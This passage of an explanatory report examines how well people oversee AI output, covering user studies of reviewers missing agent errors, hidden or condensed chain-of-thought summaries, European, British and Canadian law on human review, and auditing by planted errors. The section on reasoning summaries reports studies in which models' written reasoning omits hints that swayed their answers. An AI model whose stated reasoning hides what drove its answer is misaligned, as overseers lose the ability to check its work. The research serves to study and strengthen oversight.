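Even these conclusions are tentative, because a study of twelve people can reveal ways in which reviewers miss errors but can't measure how often they do. The interval for speed includes no difference, and the one for accuracy runs from moderate harm to a large benefit. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero, and the calculation treats judgments as independent even when the same person made several of them. The study had 24 judgments of wrong answers per display, but it would have needed about 375 to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate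 from 54% to 64%.

The third study may also have made both displays look more effective than they would be in practice. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves. Several said they would not put in that much effort in everyday life.

### Why a sensible process is persuasive

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical".

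An agent asked how much aquarium passes save should look up the pass and daily prices, multiply the daily price by the number of visits, and subtract the price of the passes. This plan looks the same whether the agent found the child's price or made it up, so a reader who approves of the plan has learned little about whether the answer is right. Suppose half of an agent's answers are right, and its steps look sensible in 95% of the runs that end in a right answer and 80% of those that end in a wrong one. Seeing sensible steps should then raise a reviewer's confidence in the answer only from 50% to 54%.

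People also tend to check the parts of a task that are easy to verify. In the third study, nine of the 12 participants checked things like arithmetic, where they could be sure of the result, and participants often missed errors elsewhere in the same task.

A trace is even less help in spotting what the agent failed to do. In most of the wrong recipe lists, the agent had not scrolled down to the site's appetiser section. The trace listed the pages it had read, but a reader could not tell from this that it had missed a section. Participants liked the list of assumptions, which was meant to make such gaps visible, but it can only include assumptions that someone has noticed.

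Hiding the process doesn't solve the problem either. Some participants found the specification view hard to follow because it separated the findings from the order the agent made them in. They went back to the full trace more often than with the other two views.

### Defects that pass the tests

Programmers seem better placed than most users to check an agent's work, because they can run it and see whether it works. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they find faults this way. Thirty-six people who knew Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two more, it had a silent defect, which the built-in checks did not detect. In the other two, it had a visible failure, where the checks failed and a comment explained the problem.

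Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They readily spotted the visible failures, but these were much easier to catch because the comment pointed out the fault and nobody could move on until the checks passed.

In 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where participants missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

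In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did some checking beyond the built-in checks, which the instructions described as covering only basic functions, but they chose the wrong things to check.

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the built-in checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
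| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes.

In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would only repeat a result that already looked right. A test with a cancelled charge would check for a real risk but miss this defect. A £50 charge followed by a £50 refund would expose it, because the balance should be zero and the program would give £50. A person would have to ask what could be wrong with refunds to think of that test.

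Asking the agent to "check the code" also counted as further checking, but it relies on the same model that made the mistake. One participant who did better noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the program treated uppercase and lowercase letters alike. The participant tested this, and the code failed.

Detection rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen the results of their earlier work. They did extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks exposed the defect, and they recognised it more often when they saw it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

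Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that participants would catch more defects if they spent longer.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. It fits older research on complacency, though in that research the effect came from long runs of reliable performance, while here a single success may have been enough.

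The 39% figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task and 8% of those in another. Real projects also have more code to read and more at stake, and one participant admitted to trying less hard because the tasks felt unimportant.

### How developers review agents at work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, most of them experienced programmers, in July and August 2025. Most never deliberately read an agent's reasoning while it worked. They kept the tasks small and reviewed the finished results.

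How closely the developers reviewed the agent's code depended on what the code was for. One developer who works on large systems reads and approves every line. Another lets the agent "run wild" when making a prototype for a demonstration.

Developers relied on four shortcuts to cope with the volume. They judged the work by the agent's plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output for anything odd, and trusted the agent when the material was unfamiliar. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

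Each shortcut saves time when the agent is right, but the laboratory studies suggest how the first two can fail. An agent can carry out a sound plan badly, and its work can pass every test because nobody wrote the test that would have caught the error. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. One developer pointed out that the whole result needs another review after each fix, because the agent may have changed other parts too.

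Two agents given the same task may make the same mistake, as with the matching verdicts on used cars, yet some developers run two agents and feel safer if their answers agree.

The interviews can't show how common each habit is elsewhere, because 12 of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all 17 were describing their own habits. However, their accounts are consistent with a comment by Boris Cherny, who works on another product, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Posting as bcherny on Hacker News, he wrote that the interface now hides the model's thinking "since most people don't look at it".

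### Summaries of the model's reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In some major products, users can't read these steps, even though they look like the most useful part of a trace because they seem to give the reasons for each action.

According to Anthropic's technical documentation page *Thinking*, the reasoning that customers see is always a summary written by a different model. On the newest Claude models, the summary is off unless the customer's software requests it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy, with summaries only on request. OpenAI's open models do make their full reasoning available, and *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass it on.

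The companies have commercial reasons for this. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, which announces limits on how customers can handle records of reasoning, says the limits are meant to protect against distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's output, which can copy much of the other model's ability.

Such a summary can mislead a reviewer because it may misrepresent the written reasoning, which may itself misrepresent what produced the answer.

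*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that the summaries shown for Claude models were about a fifth as long as the hidden reasoning, and that one summary covered only the formatting of an answer and none of the mathematics. A summary should be shorter, but a user who sees only the summary cannot tell that the mathematics is missing.

Readers may find a summary of a model's reasoning more complete than the reasoning itself. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), separate groups rated a model's full reasoning and summaries of it. Those who read summaries agreed more strongly that no major steps were missing (4.54 on average, compared with 3.33). A model's full reasoning contains many false starts, which probably look like gaps to readers.

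Researchers often test for the second gap by adding a misleading hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer but the written reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning is incomplete. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a shortcut from the question to the answer that bypasses the written steps. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites earlier work in which recent reasoning models seldom disclosed hints that had clearly influenced them.

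Another test is whether the answer depends on the written steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) had the model DeepSeek-V3.2 classify short texts as positive or negative, and found that only about 14% of its written steps were necessary to the answer. When asked to explain why each step was needed, the model wrote more about the importance of its steps, but the share that were necessary rose to just 15%.

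That figure may not hold for harder work. A capable model can probably tell a good review from a bad one without writing anything down, but it may need to write out the steps of a long calculation. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports from earlier research that how faithful the reasoning is depends on the task as well as the model. It also cites evidence that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than the explanation in its answer, which is a reason to let reviewers see the internal reasoning.

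Even with the full text, people can misjudge which parts mattered. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, removed one sentence at a time from two models' reasoning about simple maths problems to find which earlier sentences changed a later one. Eighty people then tried to pick the influential sentence from four. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In one problem about a runner, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" was the sentence that led the model to state the length of each sprint.

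The test is hard, and a reader who fails it might still catch an error. Removing a sentence often changes only the order in which a model does things, and the answer can stay the same. But failing the test does cast doubt on any reviewer's claim to have followed how the model reached its conclusion.

Better layouts help people follow a model's reasoning. In *ReTrace* (2025), readers who saw the reasoning arranged visually described the model's strategy better than those who read it as plain text. However, understanding the strategy better may not help people reject wrong answers.

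*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested that with science and maths problems too hard for the participants to solve. The participants, in five groups of 25, judged eight answers from a model, four of which were wrong. The rejection rates below were calculated from the other published figures.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct judgments |
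|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 47% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 48% | 56% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 45% | 60% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 42% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% | 60% |

The full reasoning made people more willing to accept answers, including wrong ones, while the summary barely changed anything. The full reasoning led to as many correct judgments as the arguments for and against, so Palod and colleagues go too far in concluding that only the arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The two formats led to different errors, and a reviewer whose job is to stop bad answers would prefer the arguments. But with about 100 judgments of wrong answers per group, the arguments' six-point lead over showing nothing could easily be chance.

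### A second model that briefs the reviewer

A second model can read a whole trace and write the reviewer a short briefing on what the agent did, what looks wrong and where to look. Unlike a person, it won't skim the later actions out of boredom. FaithDetector's results on work reports suggest that a model can do part of this job well.

If the briefing points to the line where the agent estimated a ticket price, a reviewer with ten minutes can check that line and skip the rest.

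However, the briefing can have the same faults as any other summary. *Faithful or Fabricated?* examines the further risk that a model acting as a judge makes up reasons for its verdict after reaching it. A reviewer who is convinced by those reasons has still not checked the agent's work.

Any error in the trace also carries over into the second model's briefing. If the trace wrongly lists three items in the basket and the second model reads only the trace, the briefing will list three items too. Mitchell and colleagues warn that when separate models plan, act and evaluate, critical information can be lost between them before any person sees the output.

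The redesigned display in the third Magentic-UI study was in effect a briefing of this kind, but written by people. They wrote it carefully and linked every point to the trace, yet participants still accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers. A model-written version might spot more faults, because the researchers deliberately repeated the agent's false claims and a second model could challenge them, but it would also make its own mistakes.

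Links from the briefing to the trace are useful, but many readers may not follow them. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used a model's answers to questions about research papers to complete a writing task. An interface that linked each claim to its evidence lowered their trust in the model but did not significantly change how much they relied on it. The time limit may have left them little chance to revise.

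*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, found that people who used the underlying evidence tended to trust the AI less, while those who used its explanations tended to trust it more. The correlations were weak, and people may have checked the evidence because they already distrusted the AI. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." If distrust is what prompts checking, the reviewers who most need to check an agent's evidence are the least likely to do so, because they already trust it.

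A briefing that reads well to everyone may therefore do little to help reviewers catch faults. Highlighting key parts of a model's reasoning has a similar drawback. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites a study in which highlighting helped people recognise right answers but also made wrong ones persuasive. An organisation can measure a briefing's effect by giving some reviewers the briefing and others only the trace, then counting how many known faults each group finds. The test should include some faults that the briefing misses.

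Where possible, the second model should check the result itself as well as the trace. It should open the basket and count the items for the pizza order, and for the billing program it should run a charge and a refund and show the reviewer the balance, which anyone can see should be zero.

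## What the law requires of human oversight, and whether oversight is tested

The main European rules require that a person be able to check an automated system, but none of them specifies what share of errors that person must catch. An organisation that counts how many known faults its reviewers find is therefore doing more than the law usually requires.

The EU's AI Act sets the most detailed duties. They cover systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants, score people's creditworthiness or help officials examine asylum claims. Article 13 requires makers to design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and describe known circumstances in which it could cause harm.

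Article 14 covers the people who oversee the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, it must enable them to:

1. understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. disregard, override or reverse the output;
5. stop the system safely.

The second item requires only awareness of automation bias, and the trial of AI-trained doctors suggests that people can know about it and still follow wrong advice. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, add that this duty falls on the maker, although the bias also depends on the conditions in which people use the system. The Act separately requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not specify how much time they should have for each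 case.

When a system identifies people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for police and border authorities. The second person adds less protection if both see the same blurred photograph beside the same high match score.

A tool that only writes summaries may be exempt from all of these requirements. The Act exempts some systems that perform a "preparatory task", provided they don't profile people or materially influence the decision. A developer could argue that summarising a file is preparatory. But an experiment would have to test whether the summary influences decisions, and the shopping and search studies suggest that it often does.

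None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. According to the law firm Cooley, the regulation delaying them took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and migration, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

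### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older European law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions based on a contract, consent or a specific law. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

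The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, since a company could have an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that only the bank had made a decision.

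The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The judges also said that treating the bank alone as the decision-maker would leave a gap in protection. The applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

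The judgment makes reviewers' behaviour legally relevant. A bank whose staff approve a fifth of applicants with poor scores after looking at their accounts can argue that the score is one piece of evidence among several. That argument is hard to make if staff approve only one in 500. The Court did not set a threshold or settle whether the same reasoning covers a written summary, which may influence a decision just as strongly without recommending anything.

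Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act also lets organisations make more decisions automatically than before, as long as they tell people and let them object and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as data about religion or health.

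European data protection authorities said in 2018 that for human involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, should consider all the relevant data, and must do more than make a token gesture. A reviewer who reads only a summary has trouble considering all the relevant data. The Home Office and its critics dispute a similar issue in the asylum cases.

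All these tests check whether the reviewer has the opportunity to correct a mistake. A conscientious reviewer with full authority and access to the whole file could pass them and still approve most of the system's errors.

### Summaries in court

Judges also review machine output, and Canadian courts have begun to set rules for them. The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federally appointed judges, published new guidelines on 20 October 2026. They include examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses of AI, according to *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026). The first edition (Felsky and Eltis, 2024) opened with a preamble against delegating judicial decisions, while the second encourages judges to use AI within limits. Eleven courts told Canadian Lawyer that the Council's guidelines shape how their judges approach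 generative AI.

Judges will not usually have to disclose that they used an AI tool, just as they do not usually have to disclose a law clerk's help. But the court as an institution should be ready to explain how it evaluated and approved its tools, what they do and how it oversees them.

The comparison with a clerk is partly fair, because the parties don't normally see a clerk's memo either. But a judge can ask a clerk why the memo leaves out a witness and get an answer from someone who read the file. If the judge asks a language model the same question, its answer may have nothing to do with what caused the omission.

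Canada's chief justice, Richard Wagner, said in June that AI might summarise documents but should never analyse the facts and the law to reach a judgment, according to Bronskill (2026). In practice, the two tasks overlap. Reducing 300 pages of testimony to two means deciding which facts matter, and that depends on what the case is about. If the summary drops a witness's remark that the street lamp was broken, the judge may never consider whether the witness could see the attacker's face.

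Quebec's courts adopted stricter joint guidelines in September, after the newspaper La Presse reported that a judge's decision cited cases that did not exist. According to *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026), judges may use generative AI to rephrase or translate their own writing and to find information within a specified set of sources. They may not use it to characterise or analyse facts, assess evidence or draft reasons. A judge could therefore use it to search a transcript for every mention of the lamp, but probably not to summarise what the witnesses established. A general description of the documents might be allowed.

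### Google's answer about a publisher

In a judgment dated 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled on whether the maker of a summary can leave readers to check it (LG München I, 2026). A publishing house and one of its subsidiaries had complained about Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written answers that appear with search results. When someone typed in the name of the publisher's online shop, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview that followed began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices, including subscription traps and frequent changes of name.

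None of the linked pages connected the publisher with the other companies named in the overview. The first source listed, a warning on a law firm's website, did not mention the publisher. The overview had apparently merged the publisher with unrelated businesses.

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, and so was liable only if it failed to act after someone pointed out an obvious violation. It also argued that users could follow the links and knew they should not trust AI answers blindly.

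The court rejected both arguments. It treated the overview as Google's own statement, because the system had weighed the sources, arranged them in its own structure and added claims that none of them contained. Google could have compared the overview with the pages it was based on. The court held that the links did not excuse Google, because the chance to disprove a statement does not normally excuse the person who made it. The overview was complete in itself and carried no sign that it might be unreliable, so readers had no particular reason to check it. The judges added that the overview would lose much of its usefulness if everyone had to check every link.

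As in the SCHUFA case, the court was also worried about a gap in protection. The publisher could not sue the owners of the linked pages, because they had never made the false claims. If Google only had to act on obvious violations, nobody would have been held responsible for a false claim that took research to disprove.

The ruling is an interim injunction that grants only part of what the publisher asked for, and Google intends to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital (2026). It concerns false statements that damage a company's reputation, so it may not help someone harmed by a summary that is accurate but leaves out a vital fact. Other German courts are moving in a similar direction, though. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes related rulings in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Hamm case can go to the Federal Court of Justice.

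### Whom oversight protects

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues against relying on human oversight. Green examined 41 policies. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require meaningful human involvement. The policies mostly assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but the evidence Green reviews suggests that people often can't judge the quality of an algorithm's advice, and that explanations don't reliably help.

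Green also argues that such a policy can do harm even if it achieves nothing, because it makes a faulty system easier to adopt and draws attention away from whether to use it at all. Suppose a welfare office wants to use software that wrongly flags one honest claimant in ten for fraud. The public might reject the plan if the software acted alone, but accept it once the office promises that an official will review every flag, even though nobody has shown that officials can recognise the wrong ones.

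The official may also be blamed. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person who may have had little control over what happened takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is Three Mile Island, where early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes more than the control panel that had misled them.

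When human oversight fails, it can be hard to divide the blame. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but did not charge the company. The driver was plainly at fault, but Uber had given one person the kind of monitoring job Bainbridge had warned about in 1983.

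A good reply to Green is that a reviewer who catches only some errors still spares some people from harm. Radiologists in the mammography study got some images right even when the suggestion was wrong, and a system acting alone would have got all of those wrong. People can also contest a decision with a human decision-maker, who can consider facts that were never in the file. A named official can be asked to justify a refusal before a judge.

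From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme operated without that check. It compared welfare recipients' reported income with averages calculated from their yearly tax records, and sent debt notices when the two differed. Officials had previously looked into such discrepancies, for instance by asking employers for pay records. The averages were wrong for many people with irregular work, and officials could have stopped many of the resulting notices by checking payslips. The government eventually refunded hundreds of millions of dollars.

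But the Australian example supports review by someone with independent evidence and time to use it. An official who saw only the calculated average could not have told that it was wrong. Similarly, people contesting a decision can't correct a summary they have never seen.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm, and produce evidence that its planned oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to approve it. The proposal doesn't call for removing people from decisions. Much of the objection would no longer apply if the welfare office could show that its officials catch nine wrong flags out of ten, but if they catch two, the promise of review is misleading. The disagreement therefore depends largely on the share of wrong flags that officials catch, which agencies could measure.

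### Planting errors

Airports have for years measured how well their screeners detect threats. Software in an X-ray machine occasionally adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag. If the screener spots it and presses a button, the machine displays a message that the threat was artificial, so that nobody searches the bag for it. It also displays a message if the screener misses the image. Over several months, the results give a detection rate for each screener in ordinary working conditions.

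The tests may also keep screeners alert. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Real bombs are far rarer than that, and errors in the output of a good AI system may be rare too.

Artificial images test only whether the screener spots a threat on the screen. Sending investigators through a checkpoint with mock explosives or banned weapons tests the whole process, including the search of passengers. In 2015 ABC News reported that American investigators had got such items through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. An organisation that uses AI summaries could similarly alter a finished summary to see whether the reviewer notices, or put an important fact into a practice file to see whether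 the summary includes it and the decision takes it into account.

Suppose the welfare office plants 20 errors among its summaries over a month, and reviewers catch 12. The estimated detection rate is 60%. With so few errors, luck matters a great deal. A standard formula for the range of plausible rates, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of planted errors and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.6 and n = 20, it runs from 39% to 78%. If 50 real errors turn up in a year, reviewers might let through as few as 11 or as many as 31. With 120 caught out of 200, the interval would shrink to between 53% and 67%. Twenty errors are enough to show that reviewers are not catching nearly everything, but not enough to rank one reviewer against another.

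A detection rate can also look good for the wrong reason, because a reviewer who rejects every summary catches all the errors. The office therefore needs to count how many sound summaries each reviewer rejects. Psychologists combine the two rates in a measure called d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound items rejected)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer can't tell good from bad. The table compares two imaginary reviewers who each read 200 summaries.

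| | Planted errors caught | Sound summaries rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 12 of 20 (60%) | 9 of 180 (5%) | 1.9 |
| Reviewer B | 16 of 20 (80%) | 72 of 180 (40%) | 1.1 |

Reviewer B is worse at recognising errors and catches more of them mostly by rejecting more often. The office might still prefer B if a missed error could leave a family without food and a needless rejection wastes ten minutes. It could not see this trade-off from the detection rate alone.

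The result also depends on which errors the office plants. Reviewers will probably notice a claimant's age recorded as 240 and miss a summary that leaves out a disability. A fair test would copy the kinds of error the system makes, including omissions, in roughly the same proportions. Staff should know that tests take place but not when, and someone has to withdraw each planted error before it affects a real claimant. Reviewers who know about the tests may read more carefully, which is a benefit as long as the tests continue.

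Researchers have run most tests of this kind on people who review AI output. Dratsch and colleagues planted wrong suggestions among mammograms, and Dissanayake and colleagues gave programmers AI output with silent defects. Those studies show what can go wrong in general, but they don't measure how often an agency's own staff catch errors made by its own software. Breast screening in Britain comes closer, because its readers regularly take PERFORMS, a test of difficult cases with known answers. However, they know they are being tested, and PERFORMS was designed to measure how well they read images, not how well they resist a wrong prompt from a machine.

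### Sampling source records and recording overrides

Planted errors measure how well reviewers catch faults that someone thought to plant. To find other faults, an auditor has to go back to the source records. The auditor should draw approved cases at random, decide each one from the full file without looking at the summary, and then compare that decision with the reviewer's. Reading the summary first would expose the auditor to the same influence as the original reviewer.

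An audit that finds no errors is reassuring only if it covers many cases. As a rule of thumb, if n randomly chosen cases contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/n. A clean sample of 30 cases is compatible with an error rate of 1 in 10, and a clean sample of 300 with a rate of 1 in 100.

The third source of evidence is a log of overrides, the cases where reviewers rejected or corrected the system's output. A count of overrides is ambiguous by itself, because a 2% override rate could mean that the system is excellent or that the reviewers aren't paying attention. The count becomes informative when combined with an audit.

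Suppose the welfare office's reviewers read 1,000 real summaries, correct genuine errors in 20 and approve the other 980. An audit of 300 approved summaries finds errors in 12, or 4%, so about 39 of the 980 probably contain errors. The reviewers therefore caught roughly 20 of the 59 summaries with errors, or 34%. Allowing for chance in the audit, the rate could be from 23% to 47%. The estimate from planted errors was 60%. Both estimates are rough, but a gap that large would suggest that the planted errors were easier to spot than the real ones.

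For this to work, the log has to include the reviewer's reason for each override and a copy of what was on the screen. It would also help to record what the reviewer thought before seeing the advice and how long they spent on the case. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and the organisations using them to keep the logs for at least six months. It doesn't specifically require a general record of overrides, and the logs may be gone by the time someone contests a decision a year later.

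Agents that work across several organisations make auditing harder. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that failures can arise between agents, beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. If an insurer's agent settles a claim with a garage's agent, the insurer's auditor may have only half of the trace. The two companies would have to agree in advance to share their records.

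The Munich case shows why it matters to keep a copy of what the system displayed. By the time of the judgment, Google's system was producing a different overview, which warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company of a similar kind. Google would not concede that the earlier versions had appeared as the publisher described. The publisher won partly because someone had saved the overviews and attached them to emails.
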